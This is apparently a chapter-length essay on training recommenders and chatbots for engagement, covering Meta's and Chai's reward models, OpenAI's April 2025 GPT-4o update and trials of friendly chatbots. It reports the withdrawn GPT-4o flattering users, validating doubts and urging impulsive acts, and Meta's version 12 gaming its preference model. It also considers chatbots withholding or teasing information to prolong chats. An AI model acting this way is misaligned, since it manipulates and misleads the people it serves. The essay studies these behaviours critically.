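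In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), a platform would have to give up almost no engagement to make its users better off. The users in this model have no inner conflict. In each round the platform offers two items, and the user takes the better one or does something else. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a high base value for a few users and a base value of −1 for the rest, so that the average is zero. If 1 percent of users love the niche, for example, it is worth 99 to them. Each item's value also varies randomly around its base.

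When a platform offers two popular items, a user takes one of them 84 percent of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 76 percent for the 99 users in 100 who dislike the niche. The hundredth user will now almost always take something, but that gain of about 16 percentage points for one person is too small to offset the lost clicks from the other 99. So when niche lovers are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows niche items and never finds out who would have loved them. Engagement is a poor guide here because it counts a choice worth 99 to the user the same as a choice worth 1.

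Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative called PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations). It first offers each user one popular and one niche item. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user loves the niche. Once that probability drops below its starting value, PEAR offers only popular items. When niche lovers are rare and love the niche intensely, a single refusal is enough to trigger this switch, because someone who valued the niche item at 99 would almost never refuse it. About 9 percent of the other users take the niche item in the first round by chance, and most of them refuse it in the next.

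The loss depends on the platform's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to future rounds. At 0 only the current round matters, and close to 1 later rounds matter almost as much.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement with PEAR | Change in utility with PEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The testing loses a few clicks at the start, but niche lovers benefit in every later round. As the discount factor approaches 1 and niche lovers become rarer, PEAR comes close to the best possible engagement and utility, although it never measures utility.

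The 53 percent is an average that hides how unequal the results are. Almost everyone does slightly worse at first, and a few people gain enormously, because in the model the niche is more valuable to the people who love it when there are fewer of them. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a simpler policy that had no advance information about users' tastes. They found a similar pattern, but only for some of the distributions they tried.

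PEAR is good evidence that a company can serve its users much better with little loss of engagement when the problem is that it hasn't discovered what they value. For example, PEAR would find the rare user who loves slow films about lighthouses. It would not help with craving, because it still learns from what people choose, so it would keep offering gambling videos to someone who wishes they could stop watching them.

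## How user behavior becomes a reward signal for chatbots

To train a chatbot on engagement, a company first has to turn its logs into a score for each reply. Chai and Meta have published how they did this. OpenAI has described a different case, in which training on users' ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

### Chai's experiments with conversation length

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They judged replies by what users did next instead of paying annotators to rate them. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote again, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a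 failure.

They trained a small language model to predict this label. For each message, the chatbot then wrote four possible replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted chance of an answer. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four replies will score about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the best of sixteen about 1.8. Going from four replies to sixteen made conversations about 14 percent longer but took more computing time.

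Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Overall, the reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent and increased retention by more than 30 percent.

On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric", meaning the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. It uses conversation length as a cheaper substitute, because a retention test takes a month and may leave people talking to a bad model for all of it. But the substitute can be misleading. In one 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with having none:

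| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people writing. The longest conversations in this test came with the smallest improvement in retention, although the paper's abstract says the longer conversations translated into better retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points.

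Users press the button for a different reply after reading the first one, so pressing it indicates disliking more directly than sending another message indicates liking. The result suggests that people came back partly because they got replies they liked. But the button isn't a pure measure of disliking, because some users may press it like a slot machine after a good reply, hoping for a more exciting one.

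### From users' chats to a new model at Meta

Nie and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot starting from Llama 3.1, one of the company's general-purpose language models. They made 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, and launched the chatbot publicly in July 2024, after the seventh version. They state that their goal was to increase engagement, and they repeated the same cycle for each version.

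The cycle starts with conversation logs, which engineers filter for privacy and safety. They then remove near-duplicates and balance what remains. At least 10 percent of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no single chatbot character may supply more than 3 percent.

Trained annotators then read a conversation with two possible replies and choose the more engaging one. In some sessions, they chat with the character and judge its replies as they go. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. The team filters out pairs in which the replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, since a model trained on them might learn to reward only those features.

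The annotators' choices train a preference model, which gives every reply a score. It uses a standard formula for paired comparisons:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The fit is far from perfect, partly because annotators often disagree about what is engaging. The last preference model in Meta's comparison picked the same reply as the annotators in 75 percent of pairs from existing conversations and 65 percent of pairs from live ones.

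Other models learn from users' behavior. Meta tried predicting five reactions: another message, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept two, the thumbs-up and p(continue), the probability that the user sends another message within ten minutes of the reply. To train the model to predict p(continue), engineers label a reply 1 if the user sent such a message and 0 otherwise.

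Nie and colleagues treat a user continuing the conversation as a sign that the content is engaging and satisfactory. They score a reply 1 if the user writes again within ten minutes and 0 otherwise. A reply therefore gets a 1 when the user writes back "that's not what I asked", and a 0 when the user gets the advice they needed and goes to bed, even if they come back the next morning to say thank you.

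Next, the engineers use the scores to pick training examples. They generate several candidate replies to a prompt and add the highest-scoring one to the training set if its score is above a threshold. Meta settled on using p(continue) and the predicted thumbs-up only in this step, in addition to the preference score. The chatbot then learns to imitate the chosen replies.

In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the chatbot writes a group of replies to the same prompt, the preference model scores them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely. Recent prompts help. In one comparison, users sent 10.6 percent more messages to a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than to one trained on prompts from older versions.

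Meta's training improves one reply at a time, starting from a fixed conversation. It doesn't directly reward the chatbot for a plan whose benefit comes ten messages later, such as holding back a secret. The chatbot could still learn a simpler habit that works in a single reply, like ending with a question.

### What the A/B tests found

In the last step, Meta runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users for a week and comparing them with users of the current version. The test measures engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a user is active, and engagement depth, the average number of messages sent by users who are active at all. If users had been active two days a week, an 8.8 percent rise in breadth would bring them to about 2.2 days.

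| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (not significant) | +3.5% (not significant) |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (not significant) |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.1% (not significant) | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4% (not significant) | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Seven did increase depth, although two of those increases could be due to chance. Only six increased both depth and breadth, because breadth fell slightly with version 8.

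Depth can also mislead on its own because it leaves out users who send nothing, so it rises if light users quit and heavy users carry on as before. Light users quitting probably doesn't explain the largest gains, since breadth rose in those versions too.

The tests don't show that the reward models caused all of the improvement. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent compared with text alone. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Needless refusals in Meta's internal tests fell from 19.6 percent in version 1 to 14.6 percent in version 15.

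People may therefore have written more because the chatbot annoyed them less. The A/B tests measured active days and messages but not enjoyment, so they can't distinguish more pleasure from more wanting. They do support the third link in the argument, that a company can train a chatbot to increase the user activity that the company logs.

### When the score went up and engagement went down

Version 12 was the exception, with depth falling by 2.9 percent when Meta tested it on the public. Before release, Meta checks how often the preference model scores a new version's reply above the old version's. Version 12 won 70.7 percent of these comparisons on prompts from users' conversations, more than any other version, but only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers.

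Nie and colleagues conclude that they had optimized too hard. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well with the preference model but did not engage people more. The same thing happened in the over-optimization experiments described earlier.

They decided to keep win rates below 65 percent and say that later versions did so, but their figures show that version 14 reached 68.1 percent on users' prompts. It also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, though a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

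Meta noticed the problem with version 12 because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making people crave conversations they didn't enjoy would have counted as a success in the same tests.

### Why Meta did not reward users' behavior directly

Meta's engineers could have used p(continue) or the predicted thumbs-up as the reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues decided against it because a chatbot could too easily exploit the flaws in these predictions. They also cite the failure of version 12 as a reason.

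The thumbs-up button is a flawed reward signal. Users often ignore it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when the chatbot gives the final answer, so training on these ratings favors long answers over useful questions. Users tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so training also favors flattery.

Any of these signals can have other flaws. The rate of positive reactions depends on the kind of conversation, and differs widely between romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. The models also relied too much on the mood of earlier messages.

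These flaws aren't specific to p(continue), but it also has an obvious one of its own. A chatbot would score highly by hinting that it had one more thing to say, as the companion Jessie did when people said goodbye, even if the thing wasn't worth hearing.

Using p(continue) only to choose training examples reduces this risk. Picking the best of a few replies is limited to what the model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can push the chatbot further toward a higher p(continue) at every step.

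Rewarding predicted user behavior may not push a chatbot in a very different direction from rewarding annotators' preferences. In a small study, the two behavioral predictions correlated highly with the preference model across versions of the chatbot, and their scores generally rose from version 7 to version 12. Rewarding what annotators found engaging apparently also produced replies that kept users writing. But the study compared whole versions, so the behavioral predictions and the preference model could still score individual replies differently, including the manipulative ones.

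Engagement also influences the chatbot through the engineers' decisions. For instance, they switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it raised breadth by 1.5 percent in an A/B test. A company can therefore steer a chatbot toward engagement by keeping the changes that increase it, even if it never uses engagement as the reward.

A chatbot's habits can become more common during training even when the reward does not favor them. In one experiment, engineers removed every emoji before the reward model scored the replies, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An increase in clinging or flattering replies after training therefore does not prove that the reward favored them.

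### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines many reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

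Adding a signal that predicts thumbs-up ratings can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main reward counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the main reward.

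OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

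For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of the update and chose one known internally as HH, whose replies users preferred and which brought more of them back each day.

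The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic.

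This episode doesn't fit the argument about wanting very well, though people often cite it as proof that training on engagement goes wrong. Users give a thumbs-up after reading a reply, so the rating is closer to a measure of liking than of wanting. If the argument is right, training should produce replies that draw people in without pleasing them, but the flattery did please people, at least at first.

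Return visits are closer to wanting, and they helped HH win. But users also preferred HH's replies, so both measures favored it, and neither account shows people returning to a chatbot they had stopped enjoying. OpenAI was also choosing among only a handful of candidates. Picking the one with the best return rate optimizes for return visits far less than training a model on them over thousands of steps would.

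The complaints after the release suggest a conflict between what people like and what they endorse. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A compliment can be pleasant to read and still be unwelcome to someone who wants an honest opinion. Repetition may also have mattered, since praise means less when every idea receives it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

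### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI went on using return visits as a measure of success. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when people return, it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that his memo called for better use of user signals.

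OpenAI's public statements in 2026 are vaguer. Its *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That feedback could be ratings, surveys or complaints, and each would measure something different. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had removed GPT-4o, then brought it back because some paying customers said they preferred it and needed more time to switch. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following month.

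According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model OpenAI released in May avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. Ending a reply with a question is one of the easiest ways to get another message, so a company training mainly on the probability that users continue a conversation would have little reason to discourage it. The change doesn't rule out training for return visits, since people may come back more often to a chatbot that doesn't prolong conversations.

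### Training on simulated users

Logs record how a user reacted to the reply they got, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. Testing every alternative on real people would be slow and might annoy or harm them. Some researchers therefore train a model to imitate users and use its simulated reactions instead.

In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used simulated user reactions to train a recommendation model. The team, which included ByteDance researchers, started with 636 million logged events from 2.5 million users of a short-video platform. They used a sample of these events to train a language model to predict whether a user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a video, given the user's last 150 interactions. A second model then proposed several items for the same user, and the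 simulated reactions served as its reward.

Such a system can optimize for almost anything the simulator predicts. Li and colleagues combine the reactions in a weighted sum and note that a company can adjust the weights to suit its business goals. In their experiments, they used a predicted rating from 1 to 5 and tested the system on books, films and local businesses. A rating is closer to liking than a click is, so these experiments don't demonstrate training on cravings. Because the simulator learned from logs, it also couldn't reliably identify cravings for a company that wanted to avoid them.

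User simulators for chatbots can respond over a whole conversation, which removes one of the limits of Meta's method. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a chatbot talks to a simulated user for many turns and receives a reward for completing a task. The same setup would work with a reward for the length of the conversation. A chatbot trained that way could learn to withhold something early because doing so increases its reward later.

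In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on real dialogues and used it to test chatbots that try to persuade customers. The chatbots with better replies did not necessarily persuade more of the simulated customers, so a company that rewarded its chatbots only for sales could end up with worse replies.

What users write can also be better feedback than whether they write back, which is what p(continue) measures. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that revises replies users found unsatisfactory, based on their next message. If someone answers a recipe with "I said no nuts", the recipe counts as a success under p(continue) because the person wrote back. The newer method uses the message as a correction and trains the chatbot on a version without nuts.

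## What weeks of conversation with a friendly AI do to wanting and liking

Meta's week-long tests could not show whether people kept enjoying its chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for a month and asked them. They conclude that people came to like a friendly chatbot less but want it more. Their trial gives good evidence that liking fades, but much weaker evidence that wanting grows.

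### Setting the dose of friendliness

In spring 2025, 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population joined the main study. They talked to Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's openly available models, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five levels of chatbot friendliness, to either discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debate British policy, and to a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

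Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make a chatbot friendlier. Written instructions are the simplest method, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it writes each word. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of warm and formal replies, then searched for a steering vector, a single list of numbers that made warm replies more likely when added at one layer of the model and formal replies more likely when subtracted.

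Multiplying that list by a larger or smaller number changes the strength of the effect. At +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's life. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved like the model Meta released. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model barely changed, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

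Increasing the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects of a warm chatbot may therefore come from its tendency to agree with people.

### What changed over four weeks

The main comparison is between the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) and the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). The table gives the average difference over the month, except in the last row, which uses data from the end of the study.

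| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

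After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring slightly of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

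Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the versions. It rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the warm versions than with the cold ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues think this matters because excitement normally fades in human relationships too, but a growing sense of mutual understanding usually replaces it.

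A month with a warm chatbot did not make people feel better or worse overall. The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.06. These results rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. The topic mattered a little more, with people who discussed personal matters ending the month 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who debated policy.

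### Who wanted more while liking less

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, which they counted as liking, went up or down over the month. They did the same for the person's sadness at the end of each week, which they counted as wanting.

| | "Wanting" rose | "Wanting" fell |
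|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0 percent of people who wanted the AI more and liked it less as showing signs of dependency. Warm chatbots made this pattern more common. It appeared in roughly 25 percent of people who got a warm chatbot and 21 percent of those who got a cold one, or one extra case for every 23 people given the warm version. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and those who discussed policy with a cold one, at roughly 27 percent and 18 percent, or one extra case for every 11 people.

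Around a fifth of the people who talked to a deliberately cold chatbot therefore showed the same "dependency" pattern, which suggests that much of the pattern has little to do with friendliness. The sorting also used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by half a point counted the same as one who came to detest the chatbot.

The table also has evidence against a separation between wanting and liking. Sadness, used here as a measure of wanting, rose for 77 percent of people whose liking rose but only 56 percent of those whose liking fell. The two tended to move together, much as psychologists expect them to in ordinary life.

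Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests for these comparisons, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction but detect it more easily. The warm versions' effect had a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the usual threshold for significance. The combined effect of warmth and personal topics had a p-value of 0.002, which would be well below that threshold in either test.

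### Did the trial measure wanting?

Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" to mean a pull that a cue sets off. Kirk and colleagues' main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A person can be sad that an evening class has finished without feeling drawn to the classroom. Such sadness may also reflect enjoyment, which would explain why it tended to rise with liking.

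Distress at going without something is closer to withdrawal than to wanting. On average, pleasure faded and distress grew in the trial, which fits opponent-process theory at least as well as incentive sensitization. Kirk and colleagues cite the original paper on opponent processes when they introduce the idea that people can keep wanting something even as they like it less.

The timing also fits sensitization poorly. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Sensitization should build up with exposure, so it should have been visible by the third Friday. A jump on the last Friday looks more like a reaction to saying goodbye for good.

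"Attachment" is also too strong a word for this measure. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots found that the studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or addiction. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' core measure covers only the response to separation, though their questions about reliance touch on seeking support in distress.

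The other evidence of wanting is a 5.8-point rise in people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship, which reflects a cognitive desire rather than a pull. A single conversation did not significantly change answers to the same question, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that repeated exposure matters. But people who had one conversation answered a month later, while those who had repeated conversations answered on the day of their last one, so the fresher experience may explain part of the difference.

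One of the trial's questions comes closer to measuring wanting. Participants rated how much they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between the daily sessions. The reliance score combines this rating with one about acting on the AI's advice. Warm versions of the AI raised that score by 2.7 points, less than half their effect on sadness.

The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance, and it separated reliance from liking more clearly. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1. They also initially rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than the policy group did, but at the reported rates of decline both differences had disappeared by the last session. The reliance question asked about "problems or decisions",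 which suits people who have been discussing their problems. That could explain the initial gap in reliance, but not its growth. This is probably the trial's best evidence that wanting and liking can separate, although it concerns the topic of conversation rather than the chatbot's friendliness.

The trial could not measure wanting through behavior because the protocol fixed how much people talked. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and 79 percent completed every session. Their attendance therefore doesn't show whether they were eager for the next conversation or came for the money.

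At the end, the researchers did offer participants one free choice. They said the servers would be shutting down, and let participants either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44 percent did so, and the odds were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But the goodbye rate did not differ on average between the warm and cold versions, since the coldest version also prompted many goodbyes. Politeness may explain many of them, as it did when people kept answering the companion Jessie.

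The measure of liking is also open to doubt, because participants rated the AI from "boring" to "engaging", and someone who craves a conversation might well call it engaging without enjoying it. Mood is a better guide to pleasure. People who discussed personal matters recorded their mood before and after every conversation, and the warm versions improved it by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did. The improvement from the warm versions shrank significantly over the month, while the cold versions showed no significant decline. So the finding that pleasure fades doesn't depend on how people understood "engaging".

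### What this implies for training

Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overstate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot over time, because its lead was greatest at the start. This is the paper's best-supported conclusion, and it doesn't depend on a theory of wanting.

How much the shrinking gap matters depends on what a company gives up for friendliness. Suppose a warmer style makes answers less accurate, and the company considers that loss as bad as 6 points of engagingness. After subtracting those points, the warm version would lead by 5 in ratings from the first conversation but trail by 2 in ratings from the twentieth. If warmth didn't reduce accuracy, the warm version would lead both times. At the rate the ratings were converging, the cold version's would have caught up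 after about two more weeks, but such trends often level off, and nobody measured this one for longer.

Even on first impressions, people rated a moderately friendly chatbot, at a dose of +0.5, the highest. Ratings were lower at +1, the friendliest setting, where people seemed to find the chatbot's displays of emotion off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also had another model grade the friendliness of 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025. Friendliness rose by about 1 point a year on a 10-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of +0.28.

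Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked with moderately friendly versions. A company choosing among these five chatbots would probably have picked the same one whether it judged them by enjoyment, attachment or users' plans to return. Training on engagement can select for wanting at the expense of liking only if the two favor different chatbots. Here both favored moderate friendliness, though they might still favor different individual replies.

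### Other trials that followed people over time

No published trial appears to have repeated this design, but other studies have measured how people feel about an AI separately from how much they turn to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that was agreeable, neutral or challenging. The fourth had no AI conversations.

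People felt better after talking to the agreeable version than after the neutral one, but their mood ratings stayed flat or dipped slightly over the weeks. Their sense of being understood by the AI grew, fastest with the agreeable version, whereas Kirk and colleagues found a decline. The two trials used different models, and participants gave ratings after each conversation in one and once a week in the other, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

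Ibrahim and colleagues also asked how inclined people were to take a personal problem to the AI and to friends and family. The agreeable version narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, an effect that appeared early and persisted. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the effect and better mood for 34 percent, with some overlap. These people seem to have turned to the AI because they liked how it made them feel, which is the ordinary relationship between liking and wanting.

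In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They had exchanged only a few messages with each, so they were choosing on the kind of first impression that Kirk and colleagues warn about.

The largest trial points to a different problem, which is that people can enjoy conversations that harm them. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those asked to talk to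 an AI enjoyed the conversations. A survey that asked only about enjoyment would therefore have missed the harm.

People in the French trial talked to the AI because the researchers had asked them to, so their usage is weak evidence of wanting. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, includes a more useful question about how many euros a person would need to be paid to give up AI for a week. The plan allows for this price rising even if wellbeing doesn't. If the price rose while enjoyment stayed the same, that would suggest some kind of separation between wanting and liking. But the price would also reflect how useful the AI is at work, and a price that someone has thought about is closer to cognitive desire than to a craving.

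Other trials have conflicting results on loneliness, partly because they measure it over different periods. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is weeks later. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the moment and continued to do so over a week of use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily conversation with Replika, a companion app, to a non-AI activity and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

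AI use can also make people lonelier even when they don't crave company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used them mainly for work and similar tasks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

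Loneliness may be another reason for the self-reinforcing demand that Kirk and colleagues worry about. They found that people who were sadder about the conversations ending were more likely to plan on seeking AI companionship. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more felt more emotionally isolated later, and people who felt less socially connected used chatbots more later. Chatbot use did not significantly predict social connection, the broader measure. The study was observational, but it suggests that loneliness could keep people coming back even if their brains never became more sensitive to the app.

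The best test of whether people want to talk to a chatbot is what they do once nobody is telling them to. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, but according to a summary by Lila Metko, both the chatbot and the fellow student reduced negative moods compared with the journal.

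The students could then keep using their chat rooms for another week. The share who kept texting their human partner was more than twice the share who kept talking to the chatbot. Two weeks with an ideally supportive AI evidently did not make students want to return to it more than they wanted to return to a stranger. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a fellow student may send the first message, and most people feel they ought to answer.

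## Whether engagement signals favor cravings that people disown

The most serious charge against training on engagement is that, among things a person likes equally, it promotes the ones they wish they didn't crave. If liking isn't held equal, the comparison can't rule out that a feed promotes these things only because people enjoy them, as some smokers enjoy the cigarettes they wish they didn't crave.

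An engagement signal contains no information about endorsement. In this invented example, a user likes four videos equally but is drawn to some more than others:

| Video | Liking | Excess wanting | Total wanting | The user's view of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday clips | 10 | 1 | 11 | Glad of it |
| A woodworking project | 10 | 2 | 12 | Glad of it |
| A language lesson with a daily streak | 10 | 6 | 16 | Glad of it |
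| Strangers having a family quarrel | 10 | 8 | 18 | Rejects it |

A feed that ranks by wanting puts the quarrel first. But if the excess for the language lesson rose from 6 to 9, the lesson would go to the top, and the user would be pleased. Ignoring endorsement therefore isn't enough to favor disowned cravings. Three conditions also have to hold:

1. The available items differ in excess wanting.
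2. People reject the pull of high-excess items more often than they reject the pull of other items.
3. Training can find those items before they drive users away.

Things that a person likes equally probably don't all attract them equally. The companion Jessie's goodbyes varied greatly in how long they kept people writing, and enjoyment explained none of the difference. Companies also have many options to choose from. In Kleinberg and colleagues' party comparison, the host can engineer the potato chips precisely enough to maximize how many the guests eat. They add that some content is more like salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

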